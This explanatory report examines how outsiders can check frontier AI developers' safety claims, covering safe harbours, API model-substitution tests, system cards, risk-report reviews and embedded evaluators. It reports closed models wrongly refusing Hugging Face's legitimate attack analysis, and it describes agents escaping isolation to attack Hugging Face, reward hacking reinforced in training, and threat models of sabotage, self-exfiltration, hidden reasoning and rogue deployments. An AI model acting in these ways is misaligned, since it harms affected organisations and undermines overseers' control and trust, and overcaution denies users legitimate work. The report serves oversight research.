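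Such restrictions are hard to object to when a model can build working attacks, but they leave outsiders with the least access to the models whose safety claims matter most. They can also block people who have good reasons for making requests that look dangerous. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to analyse the attack. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the closed models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

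### Safe harbours and reports of flaws

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue a tester who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the tester's work as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and give up claims under the part of US copyright law that forbids breaking technical locks. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the tester's account, and offer a transparent appeal if it did.

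In return, the tester would have to test only the systems the rules cover, leave other users' data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision in their existing safe harbours, which let each company judge its own critics. Longpre and colleagues wanted the test to be the researcher's actual conduct, which she could defend in court if necessary.

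One objection to both promises is that criminals would claim to be researchers. This objection is weak against the legal promise, which covers only civil lawsuits, not prosecution, and no longer protects a person who causes harm or ignores the rules. It is harder to answer for the technical promise, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are arriving, and a biologist testing the safeguards sends the same requests as someone who wants a weapon.

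Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers and give them traceable access. That would help, but a university held responsible for any misuse may well reject the riskiest proposals, which are often the ones that test the most serious claims. A safe harbour would allow testers to attack the safeguards, but they would still have to get past them, because it would not remove the filters or provide a helpful-only model.

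OpenAI was the first to respond. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. The other safe harbours the researchers reviewed mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Progress after that seems to have been modest. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which many speakers were still calling for both kinds of protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law covered software security testing and needed to explicitly cover testing for harms such as discrimination and dangerous outputs.

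A researcher who finds a flaw must also know whom to tell. Software security has settled rules about this, but Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that his procedure for AI flaws was to write a paper and post it online. A flaw in one model can affect every company that has built a product on it, so the developer may not be the only one who needs to act. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated disclosure, which included automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes about them.

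*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into three proposals. Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow common rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. The standard form would help most with checking safety claims, because other outsiders can test a report that identifies the system, its version and the steps to reproduce the flaw.

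### Does an API serve the model it names?

Every result obtained through an API depends on the provider running the model it advertises. But a provider may run a compressed version to save money, or may watermark the text by slightly altering the choice of words so that it can recognise the text later. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way for customers to detect such changes from the text alone.

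1. The customer picks 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. She collects about ten answers per prompt from the API, each up to 50 tokens long. She collects as many from a reference copy whose identity she knows, such as weights downloaded from Hugging Face, with the same settings.
3. She compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. This gives her the average similarity between two reference answers, between two API answers, and between one of each.
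4. She combines the three averages into a measure of distance.
5. She draws many pairs of samples from the reference copy alone and calculates the distance for each pair. This shows how large it can get by chance. If the API's distance is larger than 95% of these, she concludes that the API is serving something different.

The distance in step 4 is

D = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API)

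where S is the average share of positions that match. Suppose two reference answers match at 20% of positions, and so do two API answers. If an API answer and a reference answer also match at 20%, D is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0, as it should be for identical models. If they match at only 14%, D is 0.12.

In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test detected the change a median of 77.4% of the time across the alterations. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest compression, from 32 bits per weight to 16. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A harder version of the test, which compares characters instead of tokens, detected every replacement of one model by another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three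 in four.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven served something measurably different from the weights Meta had published. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of these. Some differed more from the published model than an entirely different model would have. A safety researcher who used one of those services could have wrongly attributed her results to Meta's published model.

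The test detects a difference but does not identify its cause, which might be fraud, a configuration error or a harmless update. It also requires a trustworthy reference. For closed models, an outsider can use the developer's official API as the reference and check a reseller against it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) does this for three providers of "shadow" APIs, which offer access to other companies' models. It finds that what one provider sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from OpenAI's own versions on mathematics and science questions. A second method, which identifies models by their characteristic answers, gave broadly similar results. Such services are therefore a risky substitute for an outsider who has lost her official account.

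An outsider can also detect an unannounced version change by comparing an official API's current answers with its earlier ones. But she can't check whether the public model is the one in the system card, because she has no reference to compare it with. An evaluator who had access to the model before release could provide one by keeping a few hundred of its answers to harmless prompts. Confidentiality agreements might not allow this, though, and a different system prompt could produce a mismatch even when the weights are the same.

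*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines providers who try to avoid detection. A provider could send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise audit questions and answer those with the advertised model. Partial substitution is hard to detect because D falls with the square of the substitute's share of answers. If one answer in ten comes from the substitute, D is a hundredth of its value under full substitution, and the customer needs roughly 100 times as many samples to detect the substitution. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, that is still less than $100. Extra samples don't help if the provider recognises the audit, so the prompts should resemble ordinary use.

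Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text alone were weak against subtle or adaptive model substitution. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but providers often withhold them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that can certify which model is running, which could settle the question but requires the provider's cooperation.

### When the public tests a different model

A developer can also submit a version of its model to a public test that differs from the one it releases. On the website LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high LMArena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which had ranked second. When LMArena added the version that Meta had released for download, it ranked 32nd.

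*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately on LMArena and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 release. Even if all 27 were equally good, noise alone would make the highest score about two standard errors too high on average. The ranking measures popularity rather than safety, but the same selection would inflate scores in a public ranking of safeguards.

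Outsiders could discover the Maverick mismatch because Meta had published the weights of the released model. With a closed model, the name would have been their only evidence.

### Watching deployed systems

Outsiders see little of how people use AI models. Posts on social media are often public, but a conversation with a chatbot is visible only to the user and the company. Anthropic oversees the use of its own models, which is partly why it could disclose that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Outsiders learned what the company chose to tell them. When a model's weights are open, people can run it on their own machines, so the developer may see no more of its use than anyone else does.

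Download counts are one of the few public signs of use. CAISI reported that people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often in its first month as they downloaded DeepSeek R1 in R1's first month. These counts show how widely a model has spread, which affects how much harm a flaw could do, but they don't show what people use it for.

Serious failures can still leave evidence outside the company. Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to examine the attack on its own servers, and what it found was strong evidence against a claim that OpenAI reliably contained its agents. But such evidence is available only after the harm, and the victim sees only what reached its own systems. The victim would need the developer's records to find out what instructions the agents had received and whether anyone at the company had noticed.

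## Can a reader check a claim from the published documents?

Most people's only evidence about a safety claim is what the developer publishes. For a new model this is usually a system card. Some developers also publish a risk report, an argument that the risk from their models is at a stated level. To check a claim from these documents, a reader needs enough detail to repeat the test or to see whether it supports the conclusion.

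### One claim and its evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to replacing an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used this to argue that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). The model scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic published about the survey and what the company told METR privately.

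| What a reader needs | What Anthropic published | What Anthropic told METR |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and tools | The model's name, but little about what access the employees had to it or for how long | Not stated |
| Human baseline | An entry-level researcher, as each employee pictured one | Not stated |
| Threshold and exact question | The threshold in outline | The full wording and the possible answers |
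| Number of respondents | 16 | 16 |
| Raw results | Five people first gave a less reassuring answer; after follow-up, Anthropic counted none | Summaries of the follow-ups |

The private details weakened the claim considerably. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the entry-level job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which in the survey meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which is far from a very low risk, Anthropic could still have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an answer such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

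The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher safety level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think anyone had pressed these five strongly, but it hadn't seen the conversations. It also doubted that employees can judge such questions well, because people in its own randomised trials were poor at estimating AI's effect on their work.

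Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one participant never answered the question directly. The correct result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR found the error only because Anthropic mentioned the missing answer in correspondence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and published one review of the original text and another that allowed for the correction.

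METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

A careful reader of the public report could have raised METR's most important objection to the argument, which was that a model that cannot fully automate AI research could still greatly speed it up. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction of the research. The published documents were therefore enough to check Anthropic's reasoning, but not its data.

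### Reporting standards and transparency scores

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and wrote a three-page template that developers can fill in. The standard asks developers to explain:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and how they built and graded it;
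- which version of the model they tested, and how they tried to bring out its best performance;
- how the model scored, with the statistical uncertainty, and how people scored on the same test;
- how the result affected their conclusion about risk.

STREAM covers benchmarks, not staff surveys, but most of these questions apply to surveys too. A developer that followed the standard would give readers enough information to judge a test's quality. Readers might still be unable to repeat the test, because publishing every question in a biological weapons test would be dangerous and would let developers train their models on the answers.

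Anthropic made similar recommendations in a November 2026 research post, which Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Scores can change depending on whether the questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the options. Anthropic advised developers to document how they configured a test, report the statistical uncertainty, and compare AI graders with human experts. It also warned against relying on refusal rates alone, since a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail a user in crisis.

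*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure more broadly, scoring companies on 100 indicators that cover how they build their models, the models themselves, and their use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

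The fall in the average probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index is also only a rough guide to whether anyone can check a safety claim, because a company can gain points for disclosing the sources of its training data while publishing too little about its biological tests for a reader to evaluate them.

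### Missing and late cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate one. A model weaker than one the company has already tested is unlikely to introduce a new dangerous ability. But readers need test results to confirm that GPT-4.1 is weaker, and a weaker model can still have worse safeguards.

xAI released Grok 4 that July, also without a card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release. Hendrycks may well have been right, but until then outsiders could not see which tests xAI had run or how the model had scored. The delay was about twice as long as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

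### How system cards report outside tests

Readers learn most about an outside test when the evaluator publishes its own report, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer may also summarise the test in its system card, or merely mention that outsiders took part, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro without naming the testers. The developer writes the summary or mention and decides which findings to include.

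An evaluator's own account can correct the impression a system card gives, as METR's summary did for Claude Opus 5.5. The methodology review of gpt-oss is also easy to follow, because METR published its recommendations for OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments along with OpenAI's response. METR published these in October 2025, more than two months after the models' release.

A developer's own safety report can also include unfavourable results that let readers reach a less reassuring conclusion than the company's. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra. He resigned in 2026, writing that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz argues that the Astra card was already full of warnings for anyone who read it closely.

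### Reviewing a developer's risk report

An outside reviewer can give readers some assurance about evidence they cannot see by reading the developer's unredacted risk report, asking questions and publishing a critique. The developer still chooses the argument and most of the evidence. By contrast, the evaluator METR wrote the assessment itself in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

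Anthropic tried this kind of review in 2025, partly as practice for obligations it might later adopt. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. By sabotage they meant harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company. Their argument rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4:

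1. It was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic published the report together with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR spent about two months on its review and saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It also had permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

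METR then gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, as it had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to keep signs of misalignment out of its chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions without giving them up, so clean reasoning would be poor evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first answered that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that it might not have been, so it revised parts of the report.

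This is the best evidence that such reviews are worth doing. A reader of the published report could not have found out that Anthropic's first answer was wrong, and the company apparently didn't know either.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, and that person said nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers. One person can't confirm what happened across a whole company. METR had to take many of the answers on trust, and has acknowledged that a developer could game this kind of review.

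METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much the company could infer from the model's visible reasoning. METR argued that Opus 4 might act on bad goals almost by instinct, without revealing them in its chain of thought. The model could also have recognized that it was being tested without writing this down, which would make the results of Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that becomes weaker with each more capable model.

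METR's earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Its final review, written after Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. The revisions improved the report, but readers now see a cleaner argument than the one Anthropic first wrote, and they learn about the corrected mistakes only where METR chose to describe them.

### What redactions hide

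Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what the redactions in the pilot report covered, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered details of how the company filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ, and how its internal research was going. METR thought the redactions were reasonable.

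The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how much more effective compute Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Effective compute is an estimate of the computing power a developer would need to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. A modest increase would make a sudden jump in ability less likely. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared such an estimate with METR. On this point the public had to rely on METR, which in turn relied on figures from Anthropic that it could not directly verify.

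METR reviewed another sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. METR's copy included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

In the section of the February 2026 risk report that METR reviewed, Anthropic summarised its staff survey, internal test suites and monitoring of research speed without publishing the underlying evidence. The section contained no redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. For a reader, this kind of omission can be worse than a redaction, which at least shows where something is missing. What the one-line summary of the survey had left out came to light only through METR's private correspondence.

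### The reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has provided for a new risk report every three to six months since February 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company says only that it will "work towards" comprehensive, public external review of these reports. The August report had no general outside review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, could have requested one but had not.

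Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated R&D stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the best tests no longer distinguished between strong models. The report's contents page lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so a reader comparing it with the previous report needs to check for changes in the definitions as well as the ratings.

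METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions.

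For the section on automated R&D, METR also received extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is serious because an early-warning threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

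METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The delay is understandable for a thorough review, but it meant that readers got a check on models the company had already superseded.

The same day, METR published a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

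ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the study's main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

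His argument is reasonable, but readers lose a lot when the evidence is hidden. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have weighed it differently if they had been able to see it.

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the report with access to internal documents. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, its review called the report mostly candid but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, especially of the risks the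 model itself poses. Still, the review warned readers that the report omitted an important incident, though they could not learn what it was.

The August report also disclosed a failure that a review of the February report was unlikely to catch. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting switched off Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. The setting also switched off logging, so the traffic never reached any monitoring system. About 50,000 contractors used those platforms, and 133 million conversations passed through them.

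Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely, and the company found no clear malicious use. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems exist.

The February report had not covered these platforms as a source of risk, and METR had not reviewed the report's sections on biological and chemical weapons. Even the full unredacted report would have shown a reviewer only what Anthropic believed at the time. Someone had to go back to the raw transcripts to find the failure.

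## What did evaluators see once they worked inside the companies?

In 2026, some developers began letting evaluators examine unreleased models and raw records directly. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some evaluators work in their offices.

### One assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

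Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the company was progressing. METR says it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier external evaluations. The access Google and Meta gave also went well beyond the outside testing on record for either company in late 2025.

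METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The pilot assessed companies rather than products and was not tied to a launch. This improves on pre-release testing, which can finish after staff are already using a model widely.

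The pilot was much weaker as a way to hold any one company to account. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participant decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until it gave that approval, a company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company could also leave because it disliked its private report, which gave METR a reason to be tactful.

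METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out such claims is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because readers can't use a finding about "internal agents" at four companies to check what any one company says about its own.

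METR still criticised Anthropic publicly in May 2026, the month it published the pilot. It said that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In 2026 METR also ran embedded tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three researchers investigate on its premises, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the researchers' access in unusual detail.

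The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July, but the difference matters little because virtually all the transcripts the researchers reviewed date from 7 July or later.

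OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the researchers back twice, after each of their first two draft reports pointed out problems with the data.

| Visit | What the researchers worked with | Limit on their use of OpenAI's models for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected | 40 million tokens a minute |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with answers about how OpenAI had assembled the data | 180 million tokens a minute |
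| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first | 400 million tokens a minute |

The first set of transcripts was a poor basis for conclusions about the whole group of agents. OpenAI had found those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address, which was likely to miss agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board during the incident. The larger set let the researchers correct at least one basic misunderstanding. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent.

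They also tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they could read a little over 90% of that activity. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's selection.

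OpenAI deserves credit for the return visits, and the researchers also spoke in some depth with nine of its staff. But the researchers never had direct access to the company's data systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody could check whether the model would do the same thing under different instructions.

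Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The three researchers could not read them in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. This was awkward because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data for one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and described one plainly malicious act as fairly innocent. The researchers saw no sign that the agents had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

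On the forum LessWrong, where the report is titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter called this method unacceptable and said it would fail catastrophically if models really were scheming together. The criticism is fair, and the researchers concede much of it. Using another company's model would have reduced the risk of collusion, but OpenAI would have had to send its raw transcripts to a competitor. Reading the transcripts by hand would have taken far longer than six days.

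The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and how well the company had investigated it. It also excluded the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and, most importantly, how the behaviour had arisen during training.

OpenAI covered that subject in its own report, published the same day. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task. They could describe independently what the agents did, but the explanation of why the agents did it still rests only on OpenAI's word.

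### Why evaluators want to see the training run

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught behaviour that arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to a warning.

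Apollo had proposed a remedy in July, before outsiders knew of the attack. MINT Research describes three kinds of access in the proposal. An evaluator could test intermediate checkpoints, examine the training data and records of the model's attempts at training tasks, or review how the developer reacted when something looked wrong. The last kind matters because a developer might respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction can be reasonable on its own, but enough of them could train the model to hide its intentions.

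Some evidence suggests that testing checkpoints from during training can reveal changes that a test at the end would miss. Apollo studied checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training. In one scenario, which involved breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with the preferences of the system grading it over those of its developer 40% of the time. A later checkpoint did so 87% of the time. An evaluator with only the later checkpoint would see a worrying score but would not know that it had risen during training. Because this is one scenario and Apollo had given the checkpoints extra training for the experiment, the figures are better evidence of a trend than of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

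Apollo wants to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the argument. But its point about who should do them is good, because a developer has strong reasons to look for training faults that make its product worse and much less reason to look for faults that would only embarrass it.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

Anthropic gave outsiders the most access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. This is close to what the AI Evaluator Forum had asked for after the September pledges. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

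Few evaluators will have access like METR's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | None |
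| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR finds about its risks, incidents and practices. Even METR's access has limits, but news reports disagree about what they are. Reuters writes that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA, in a shorter report from the same day, writes that Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details from METR's publications. METR would be much better informed under CNA's version, because its evaluators could read the redacted material and take it into account in their conclusions.

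If METR can't see customer data, it would have trouble checking claims about how people misuse Claude or how well the filters work on real traffic. The ban on sharing architecture details matters less for most safety claims. It could matter for a claim that a model's written reasoning shows how it reaches its answers, because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

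METR has published several assessments of Anthropic since the announcement. The lightweight review published five days later relied little on the new access. The two assessments of 5 November are probably a better guide to what a team inside the company can learn.

SecureBio has the much smaller task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous one. A review of one chapter is unlikely to uncover a failure like the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review.

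METR now has deeper access than Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, handles Accenture's part of the work, which would include model evaluations, adversarial testing, and assessments of whether models behave as intended. In October Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is less worrying for now because the evaluator with the deepest access is a nonprofit. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

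### Can six people audit a laboratory?

Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that an employee's access brings. He has seen small teams audit large organisations, find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, and leave everything else unexamined.

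The investigation at OpenAI supports his point about the volume of material. Three people spent a few days studying a single incident, which produced far less material than a whole company does, and they still had to hand most of the reading to unreliable AI agents.

A small team can still learn a lot if it chooses what to read. Suppose six evaluators have time to read 60 internal records and pick them at random. If 5% of all records show a certain problem, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only one record in 10,000 shows it, the chance is about 0.6%. The team could therefore discover that careless practice is common, but would almost certainly miss a rare and serious incident unless somebody told it where to look. The evaluators need to pick the records themselves because a company would mainly pick ones it wanted them to see.

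Other security practitioners were more positive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week, and Darin Fredde of Ridge Security argued that outsiders bring assumptions and questions that internal teams may not have considered. Like Krell, both work for security vendors, and none of the three had studied the results.

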